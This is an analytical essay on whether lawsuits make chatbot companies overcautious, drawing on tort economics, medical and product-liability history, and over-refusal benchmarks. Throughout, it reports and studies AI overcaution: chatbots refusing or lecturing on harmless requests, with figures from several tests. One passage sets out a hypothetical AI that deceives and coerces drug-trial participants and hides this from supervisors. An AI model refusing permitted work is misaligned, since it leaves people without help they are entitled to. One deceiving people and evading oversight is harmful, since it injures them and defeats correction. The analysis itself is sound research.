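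Process duties vary in strength. The failed order against LabMD and the FTC's order against Rite Aid both imposed them, but the Rite Aid order was stronger because it backed its required tests with a duty to shut down an unsafe system. A judge can strengthen such a duty further by setting a pass mark for the tests.

Performance thresholds are the best choice for most safeguards that depend on a classifier, but a judge should not set the numbers immediately. The judge could first give a court-appointed expert 90 days to measure how often the safeguard misses harmful conversations and blocks harmless ones, and meanwhile require simple features, such as showing a crisis-line number. The parties could then argue about the limits using the same figures. The Justice Department and Meta did something similar with housing ads, agreeing on targets only after Meta had built the system.

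## Does the threat of damages make companies overcautious?

Even if judges learned to write balanced orders, AI companies would still face lawsuits for money. A limit on false alarms helps only where a court has imposed one, while anyone a chatbot injures can ask a jury for damages. This threat can lead a company to make its chatbot refuse too many requests, because the company pays for the harm the chatbot's answers cause but receives little of their benefit.

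### The incentive to refuse

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller her child can safely take. Let *b* be what the company earns by answering such a question rather than refusing it, *p* the chance that the answer leads to a serious injury, and *D* the damages the company would then pay. The company profits from answering if *b* > *pD*. Society gains if *B* > *pH*, where *B* is the answer's benefit to everyone, including the company, and *H* is the harm from an injury.

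The company refuses too much when *pD* > *b* but *pH* < *B*, and too little when *pD* < *b* but *pH* > *B*.

Suppose one conversation in ten million ends in a $10 million award, and the company earns one cent per conversation. Its expected liability is $1 per conversation, so it loses 99 cents on average each time it answers. If the award equals the harm and the answer is worth $3, society gains $2 on average from each answer, but the company does better by refusing.

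The jury has made no mistake in this example, but the company pays for all of the harm and keeps only a third of one percent of the benefit. It could in theory charge the mother more than $1 for the answer, and she would pay it. But people pay for chatbots by the month or not at all, so the price does not reflect the risk of each question.

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses a similar example about medicine doses. He argues that a developer that must pay whenever someone uses such information for self-harm may make its model "clam up far more often than is desirable".

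The company's decision changes if the assumptions do:

| Assumption | Average gain from answering instead of refusing | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The original case | −99 cents | Refuses |
| One refusal in 8 million also leads to a $10 million award | 26 cents | Answers |
| One refusal in 50 loses a customer worth $60 | 21 cents | Answers |
| The company owes nothing if it takes reasonable care, which costs 0.2 cents per conversation | 0.8 cents | Answers |
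| The same, but courts wrongly blame a careful company in 5% of injury cases | −4.2 cents | Refuses |
| Only one victim in 200 sues | 0.5 cents | Answers |

American courts rarely hold anyone liable for refusing to help. The law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, and a company that declines to answer a question is in much the same position as a bystander. If a chatbot refused to tell a father which symptoms were dangerous and his child died as a result, he would probably lose a suit against the company.

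Losing customers can correct a company's overcaution without the courts, but only if a rival answers the questions the company refuses. If every chatbot company faces the same lawsuits, they may all refuse. People who ask rare or embarrassing questions also have little influence, since a company loses few subscriptions by turning them away.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a careful company can afford to answer. But courts make mistakes, and in this example a careful company would stop answering if they wrongly found it negligent in more than 0.8% of injury cases. A company also pays its lawyers even when it wins. Ramakrishnan acknowledges these problems, but points out that judges in negligence cases can dismiss weak claims early, for instance by ruling that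 the company had no duty to prevent that kind of harm.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" product liability in the United States has drifted toward a negligence standard for defects in design or warnings, where the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Some campaigners want a stricter rule for AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable and let injured people bring class actions.

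If few victims sue, the company answers the mother's question, but it also answers questions it should refuse. For example, it would still earn half a cent by giving an answer that is worth only ten cents to everyone and carries the same $1 of expected harm.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people injured by negligence rarely sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) compared more than 30,000 New York hospital records with malpractice claims. Fewer than 2% of the injuries that reviewers attributed to negligence led to a claim, and most of the claims came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. Chatbot users may be more likely to sue after an obvious disaster, because the transcript survives. But someone whose delusions slowly worsened may never connect them with a chatbot.

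### What doctors do when patients can sue

Critics call it defensive medicine when doctors order unnecessary tests or treatment to avoid lawsuits. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared states that had passed laws directly reducing doctors' liability, such as caps on damages, with states that had not. These laws cut medical spending by 5 to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

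Liability affected treatment more for patients with less severe heart disease, for whom doctors had more discretion. According to NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, a summary of this research, the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

States that limit liability may differ from other states in ways that also affect spending. Frakes and Gruber (2019) avoided much of this problem by studying the US military's health system. Active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for negligent care, while their family members treated at the same hospitals can. When a base hospital closed, more patients went to civilian hospitals, where both groups can sue. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the reduction came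 from fewer diagnostic tests, according to *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study.

The threat of lawsuits therefore changes what doctors do, but only moderately, and it might change a chatbot's behavior more. Because a patient can sue over a test that wasn't ordered, doctors who fear lawsuits order more tests, and an insurer or the patient usually pays for them. A chatbot company with the same fear can make its chatbot refuse more requests, and it loses almost nothing by doing so.

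### Products that disappeared

About 30 million women took the morning-sickness drug Bendectin between 1956 and 1983. Parents filed some 2,000 claims alleging that it had caused birth defects. Its maker, Merrell Dow, eventually won nearly all the cases, and large studies did not find that the drug caused birth defects. But the company stopped selling it in 1983. The California Supreme Court noted in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that the cost of insurance had nearly equaled the drug's entire income.

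*Bendectin and Birth Defects II* (Kutcher, Engle and colleagues, 2003) found that birth defects did not decline after women stopped taking Bendectin, while the rate of hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy doubled. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name in 2013. Lawsuits that mostly failed had left American women without an approved drug for the condition for 30 years.

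Vaccine makers faced similar suits in the 1980s over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The court in *Brown* reported that suits rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985, and that the price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, $8 of which was for an insurance reserve. Manufacturers left the market, and in late 1984 health officials asked doctors to postpone some booster shots because they expected a shortage.

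Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children, and by sharply limiting suits against manufacturers. The *Brown* court used both examples to explain why makers of prescription drugs should not be strictly liable for a drug's design.

A vaccine maker earns little from a dose that also protects the child's classmates, so it closely resembles the company in the invented case. DuPont was in an even more extreme position, because it supplied only about five cents' worth of plastic for each jaw implant made by Vitek, the leading manufacturer. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants broke apart inside patients, and the patients then sued DuPont (Galasso and Luo, 2019, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*).

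DuPont won every case that went to trial, but 651 suits cost it more than $40 million over ten years, or about $60,000 each. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and so did other large suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because the suits were about those. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Implant patents by American companies also fell relative to those by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

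A developer of a general-purpose model could behave like DuPont. Implants brought plastics suppliers a tiny share of their revenue, so the suppliers lost little when they stopped selling to implant makers. An AI company similarly loses little by making its chatbot refuse all questions about drug doses. It is much less likely to make the chatbot refuse all health questions, because many customers would notice.

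### Removing whatever someone complains about

American copyright law gives online services a reason to remove too much. A service that hosts files generally owes no damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains, but it loses this protection if it keeps the material. The law also shields the service from liability for removing lawful material by mistake, as long as it follows the rules for notifying the user and handling objections.

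*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of requests, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4% were questionable for other reasons, such as ignoring a possible fair use. These figures do not show how many requests Google wrongly granted.

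A small Dutch experiment tested how companies respond to copyright complaints under similar European rules. In *The Multatuli Project* (2004), Sjoera Nas of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871 with ten internet providers. She then complained on behalf of an invented society that the text infringed its copyright. Seven providers removed it, even though the copyright had expired long before. The providers earned almost nothing from one customer's page, and investigating the complaint would have cost more than deleting it.

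Copyright complaints identify particular material, but an AI company has to predict which of millions of future answers will lead to a suit. It may therefore block a much wider range of content than a company responding to copyright complaints would.

### Evidence that liability improves safety

Lawsuits also give companies a reason to reduce *p*. In the invented case, suppose a better safeguard costs 0.3 cents per conversation and reduces the chance of an injury to one in two billion. Expected liability falls to half a cent, so the company can answer and still make a profit. Without the threat of damages, it would save the 0.3 cents and leave the risk unchanged.

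In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the sued companies became about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products of the kind involved in the lawsuits. Their rivals in the same product category cut back about half as much. But the decline did not spread to other kinds of devices, and it ended within about two years after the litigation did.

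Defendants also filed more safety-related patents while being sued. For devices introduced during or after the litigation, injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of reported problems. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so this is only modest evidence that the devices were safer. In earlier research, they found that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to buy safer equipment.

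The implant suppliers and the device companies behaved differently largely because they had different amounts of business at stake. A company that mainly sells heart valves has to keep improving them, whereas DuPont could stop supplying implant materials. Chatbots are an AI company's main business, so it is more likely to improve their safeguards. But any single subject is a small part of that business, so the company may still have its chatbot refuse to discuss the riskiest ones.

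Companies may also delay improvements during a lawsuit, because plaintiffs could present a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. Galasso and Luo suggest this as one reason new products returned only after litigation ended. However, Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats while families of some teenage users were still suing it.

### Harms too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks the larger danger is that damages will deter AI developers too little. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that ordinary damages cannot account for a catastrophe so large that nobody could compensate the victims. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion in harm, it can pay at most a tenth of it. In the model above, *D* stops rising once it reaches the company's total assets, while *H* continues to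 rise.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem on a smaller scale, among start-ups that sell AI legal advice and could not pay for a serious mistake. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing ruinous claims may take even bigger risks, because it has little left to lose and only a large success could save it.

Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks when smaller accidents reveal those risks. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

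Courts could not easily award the damages Weil proposes today. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times. The jury would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

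Weil's proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first, and he acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that it would not work for a danger without such warnings. A commenter on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post about his framework, raises the related concern that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely.

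Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree most clearly about strict liability. Weil prefers it to a negligence rule, which requires only established precautions, because it rewards developers for inventing better ones. He argues that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits, and that governments should subsidize AI development that benefits the wider public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to a particular question. In the invented case, the company would still lose 99 cents per answer even if it received a $100 million grant.

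Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday advice, and Weil about catastrophic risks. The AI system in Weil's example deceived people and evaded supervision, and society loses almost nothing if developers become overcautious about such behavior. But dangerous questions about drug doses look much like useful ones, so overcaution there would lead to refusing useful questions too.

Ramakrishnan's proposal partly reflects this difference. If a chatbot clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let a jury find the company negligent without further proof of what it did wrong. Someone harmed by accurate and generally useful information would still have to prove that the company was careless. Companies would therefore face the most pressure in cases where refusing or redirecting the user does the least harm.

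### How a conduct term can help or make things worse

A company is overcautious partly because it does not know what a jury will consider reasonable. A conduct term can reduce this uncertainty by specifying what level of safety is enough. If an order allows ten misses per million conversations, a company below the limit has no reason under that order to block thousands more harmless conversations to avoid one more miss.

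There is some evidence from the medical device industry that this kind of certainty helps. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the design of a device that has passed the most demanding federal review. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices then fell, and that the remaining suits no longer led to fewer new products. Those suits may have been about manufacturing mistakes rather than design, so it is unclear how much the certainty itself mattered.

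A consent decree gives a company less protection than *Riegel* did. It settles only the parties' claims, so a parent who was not a party can still sue and argue that the agreed limit was too lax. Complying with the decree would be useful evidence of reasonable care, but usually not a complete defense. A legislature could give more protection by requiring courts to presume that a company took reasonable care if independent tests showed that it met published limits on both misses and false alarms.

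A poorly chosen conduct term can give a company a reason to be overcautious beyond the threat of damages. If the term bans certain outputs and penalizes only failures to block them, the company has a reason to avoid the subject, much as the opioid settlement gave distributors a reason to block legitimate orders.

An order can also preserve overcaution that would otherwise fade. A company that worries only about damages can relax its safeguards as soon as it builds a better classifier or wins a test case. A company under a decree to refuse every question about drug doses must first persuade the other side or a judge to change the terms, even if the refusals have turned out to harm patients. Judges can avoid this by letting the company replace a required refusal with a new safeguard once an independent test shows that the safeguard misses no more dangerous requests and blocks fewer harmless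 ones.

Finally, a conduct term can require a company to look for problems it would rather not find. Ramakrishnan warns that the fear of damages discourages developers from investigating the harm their models cause, because the results could help plaintiffs. Galasso and Luo found that public reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely, while reports in a database that the regulator kept confidential did not. A court can order an AI company to measure how often its chatbot fails, and can excuse failures that the company promptly reports, as the opioid settlement does for computer errors.

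## Have lawsuits made chatbots refuse too much?

If the threat of damages makes companies overcautious, the effect should be easiest to see in conversations about suicide, because most of the suits against chatbot companies concern suicide and a company earns almost nothing by answering one more question about it. Since the first of these suits in October 2024, Character.AI and OpenAI have become much stricter with teenagers. But OpenAI loosened some of ChatGPT's rules for adults while adults were suing it, and some of the highest rates of over-refusal are on subjects that play little part in the suits.

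### Suits and product changes

| Date | Suits and other pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds a crisis-line pop-up and stricter filters for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI releases a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
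| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven chatbot companies, and a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | OpenAI launches parental controls and announces age prediction |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 to handle distress, and promises looser rules for adults |
| November 2025 | Seven plaintiffs sue OpenAI, most of them over harm to adults | Character.AI closes open-ended chats to minors |
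| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle with the families | OpenAI introduces age prediction |
| March 2026 | A California court has just grouped the ChatGPT cases together | OpenAI releases a model that refuses less, and shelves its "adult mode" |
| May 2026 | | ChatGPT starts carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
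| October 2026 | Nine more states sue OpenAI | |

Character.AI announced its first changes on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a pop-up that appears when the software detects keywords about suicide or self-harm, and closer filtering for minors. The company could hardly have built these features in a day, so unless it already knew that Garcia was about to sue, the suit probably influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision to build them.

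Character.AI released its model for teenagers days after the Texas families sued. But Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company had developed it over the previous month, so most of the work came after Garcia's suit and before the Texas suit. Character.AI said it aimed to steer the model away from sensitive or suggestive replies.

Lawsuits were one of several pressures on Character.AI when it announced that it would close open-ended chats to minors. The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, mentions the FTC's inquiry and a press investigation of a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with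 a reporter who had said she was a child. California had adopted its law two weeks before the announcement, and two senators had announced a bill on companion chatbots the day before. The ban affected about a tenth of the company's 20 million users and is the broadest refusal in the timeline.

### OpenAI tightens and loosens

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" but not to the suit. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and that it was adjusting their thresholds. It gave no figures for the extra false alarms this might cause.

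A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it planned to move conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason at length before they answer. It said this work was "already underway", which is plausible for the routing because ChatGPT already had software that chose between models. The suit may have hastened the parental controls, which the Raines had just asked a court to order.

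On September 16, Altman announced in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and treat doubtful cases as under 18. It would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting", although it could help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) credits conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. Adam Raine's father testified to the Senate subcommittee on the day of Altman's announcement, so pressure from Congress explains the changes at least as well as pressure from the courts. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. According to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026), the feature arrived as the company was preparing to allow adult content, which required telling adults from children.

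Altman has come close to admitting that ChatGPT was overcautious. In October 2025, he wrote that OpenAI had made it "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he promised to relax the restrictions in most cases, because the company had new tools and had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

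In March 2026 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's most-used model, GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) says users had complained that the old model refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded preachy. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model began with a long explanation of why it would not help anyone hit a real target, while the new one asked about the bow and started calculating.

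The same month, OpenAI shelved its plans for erotica. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) instead attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups.

The later changes mostly added safeguards for people at risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that let the model take account of warning signs from earlier chats. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets adults name someone for OpenAI to alert, and cites evidence that social connection protects against suicide. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the teenagers' version should not use romantic language,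 encourage dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI attributes these rules to developmental science and expert advice, but they also resemble what several plaintiffs want.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company will keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Any defendant has reason to say this, because plaintiffs could quote an admission that a suit had forced a change. The difference in how OpenAI treats minors and adults is better evidence. If damages were the main cause of stricter behavior, OpenAI should have become stricter with adults too after the suits of November 2025, but four months later it released a model that refused less. Juries may sympathize more with children, which could explain the difference, but so do legislators and journalists, so pressure from them could also explain it.

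### How often do chatbots refuse harmless requests?

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting the refusals. XSTest, from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones to identify models that answer everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts written by language models, including a hard subset of roughly 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

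The older tests have become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection whose harmless prompts look more dangerous. Two models from other companies graded each reply, which counted as a refusal only if both classified it as one. A person who checked 100 replies agreed with the graders 91% of the time.

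| Test | Subject | Harmless prompts refused in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Everyday questions with alarming words | 0.4–2.8% across six models |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | Prompts that older models refused | 23.6% by Claude Opus 5, including blocks |
| FalseReject | Prompts that look more dangerous | 15.2–45.2% across six models |
| RefusalBench | Biology research | 41.7% by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91.7% by Claude Opus 4.7 |

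On the hard OR-Bench prompts, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A test of the model alone would have missed about three quarters of the failures.

The biology figures come from *RefusalBench* (2026), which gave each model 12 harmless research prompts five times. Refusals rose between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although the newer model was no better at catching harmful requests. Twelve prompts are a small sample, but a refusal rate of 91.7% is too high to be due to chance. None of the suits against chatbot companies described earlier is about biology research. Anthropic's worry that its models might help someone make a biological weapon is a more likely cause of the refusals than fear of having to pay damages.

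Refusals can also depend on trivial features of a prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) left Claude Opus 5.5 out of its analysis because the model refused so many of the invented decisions it was given. It refused one task 89% of the time when the risky option came first and 1% when the safe option came first. This looks like an ordinary defect in a filter, since no company would choose that pattern to avoid liability.

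The test designers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so these percentages don't measure how often real conversations end in a needless refusal. They also don't separate out questions about suicide.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

Two weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI changed how it trains models to refuse, so their suit cannot have been the reason. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that earlier training taught models to either answer or refuse each request, which made their responses depend too much on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when the user asked for the same details more bluntly.

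The new method, safe completions, scores the reply. During training, one grader rates the reply's safety, *s*, and another rates its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative counts as partly helpful. The scores below are invented.

| Reply to a risky question | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
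| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A useful answer with slightly too much detail | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| A general explanation with safer alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Since the two scores are multiplied, a helpful but dangerous answer scores nothing and a bare refusal scores very little. The model does best by giving as much help as it safely can. When asked about the fireworks, GPT-5 withheld the numbers but pointed the user to the relevant standards and the manufacturer's data.

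To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal activities. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% of the replies from the version with the older training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

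The released models differed in the same direction. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though GPT-5 was also a more capable model. In the controlled comparison, however, the new version was a little less safe when users openly asked for help with illegal acts.

The results cover illegal activities, erotica, hate and private information, but not self-harm. OpenAI also did the testing itself. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a company can reduce needless refusals without losing much safety, so a company that is sued has a better option than refusing more.

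The method can also make over-refusal harder to see. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply about archery offered general physics but withheld what the user wanted. A grader that counts only outright refusals would probably record it as an answer.

### Answers about suicide

Many studies of how chatbots answer suicidal users do not separate dangerous answers from needless refusals.

In 2025, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, compared chatbots with clinicians on 30 questions about suicide. Experts rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly, and the researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very high-risk ones.

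The chatbots did much worse with the questions in between, where their willingness to answer did not follow the experts' ranking. Gemini was the most reluctant and declined even some requests for basic statistics. RAND tested models from 2024, before the Raines sued, so their suit did not cause Gemini's overcaution.

The same review describes errors in both directions when chatbots assessed written cases. In cases about veterans, chatbots rated the most urgent as less serious than mental health professionals did, and the least urgent as more serious. GPT-4o recommended a hospital for every veteran, whatever their level of risk.

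OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. But "undesired" could mean too dangerous or too dismissive, and OpenAI did not give separate figures for the two. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so any measure of over-refusal on this subject will include many disputed cases.

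OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people.

The model that OpenAI made less preachy in March 2026 gave unsafe answers about self-harm slightly more often. The failure rates in the table come from deliberately difficult tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026).

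| Model | Unsafe answers, fixed conversations | Unsafe answers, simulated long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 12.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 10.5% | 8.9% |

OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm when it tried the new model with real users, so the change may have done little harm. But the tests in the table only check whether a reply breaks OpenAI's safety rules, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. OpenAI did not publish how many harmless questions about suicide each model refused, and without that figure nobody outside the company can tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

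The most recent study gives little support to the idea that chatbots have become steadily more cautious about suicide. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. Every chatbot told the user to seek help, nearly always in its first reply. When the user repeatedly declined, some chatbots dropped the suggestion almost at once, while others repeated it through nearly ten refusals. The study tested five chatbots in both an older and a newer version, and the newer version stopped suggesting help sooner in all five cases.

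Giving up sooner may help or harm users, because repeating a crisis number ten times may drive someone away, but never mentioning it again may leave someone in danger. The scripts cannot show which happens more often because they involved no real users.

The strictest rule about suicide applies to teenagers. Read literally, the ban Altman announced would stop ChatGPT from helping a 16-year-old with an essay on Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) has since described the rule more narrowly, as reducing teenagers' exposure to "depictions of self-harm". The company also says ChatGPT for Teens preserves their ability to learn and create. It now publishes test results for teenagers on sensitive subjects, but its announcement does not mention testing whether ChatGPT refuses their harmless questions.

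Adults can end up under the same rules by mistake, and OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. Those affected can regain full access by sending a selfie to an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new prediction can also move a user from the adult version to the teenagers' one, so a novelist could lose help with a chapter about a suicide halfway through writing it.

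### What deflection does to users

No published study appears to follow suicidal people after a chatbot has turned them away. *RAW* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, estimating how refusals affected ordinary users in recorded chatbot conversations. After a refusal, users of the original GPT-4 from March 2023 were 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The effect shrank to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

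People therefore do leave when a chatbot refuses, though less often with later versions. The study does not show where they went. They are better off if they called a friend, but may be worse off if they opened a less careful chatbot.

Meetali Jain, who represents several of the families suing Character.AI, welcomed its limits on minors but raised a similar concern. She told Nolan that the company had not addressed how suddenly cutting off young users would affect them psychologically if they had become emotionally dependent on its characters. Her warning deserves attention because she has little reason to exaggerate the harm of a restriction her clients wanted, but it is not data. Character.AI could have surveyed its teenage users before and after November 2025, but there appears to be no public sign that it did.

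A better study would recruit adults who already discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot and, with clinicians on call, randomly vary the chatbot's responses. Both groups might get a crisis number, one with a short supportive reply and the other with a longer conversation. A day later, the researchers could ask both groups whether they had contacted anyone. Neither group would get dangerous information, so an ethics board might approve the study.

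### How to isolate the effect of lawsuits

No published study appears to separate the effect of lawsuits on chatbot refusals from other influences. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than earlier ones, but its prompts were designed to draw out harmful replies. It also compared model versions rather than periods before and after a lawsuit, so refusals might have fallen faster without the lawsuits.

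A researcher could make progress by comparing a company that has just been sued with one that has not, on a subject the suit concerns and one it doesn't. Every week, the researcher should send the same harmless but sensitive prompts to each company's public chatbot. Suppose the refusal rates came out as follows.

| | Before the suit | After the suit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sued company, suicide | 6% | 14% | +8 points |
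| Sued company, lock-picking | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| Other company, suicide | 5% | 8% | +3 points |
| Other company, lock-picking | 9% | 10% | +1 point |

At the sued company, refusals about suicide rose by 6 points more than refusals about lock-picking. Comparing the two topics removes any general shift, such as a new model that refuses more of everything. At the other company, the difference was 2 points, which might come from a new law or new advice from clinicians. The estimated effect of the suit is therefore 6 − 2 = 4 points.

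The study would need many prompts. With 500 in each of the eight groups, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, so an effect of 4 points could easily be chance. With 3,000 in each group, it would be about 1.5 points. Using the same prompts before and after would reduce the error somewhat. But more prompts cannot make up for having only one suit, so the researcher would have to repeat the comparison for many suits and companies.

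Biology would be a poor choice of second subject for Anthropic, because its models' refusals on biology questions rose sharply for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

Other companies may also react to a suit because they expect to be sued next. OpenAI's lawyers surely read Garcia's complaint against Character.AI. If every company becomes more cautious, the subtraction removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure, and the estimate will be too low.

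News coverage is harder to account for, since a suit and the first articles about it often appear on the same day. Court rulings would separate the effect of legal risk from that of news coverage better than new suits would. When Judge Conway let Garcia's case proceed in May 2025, the expected cost of a bad answer rose for every chatbot company, but the public learned little new about the chatbots. A researcher could check whether refusals about suicide rose in the following weeks, and whether they fell after rulings that favored a company.

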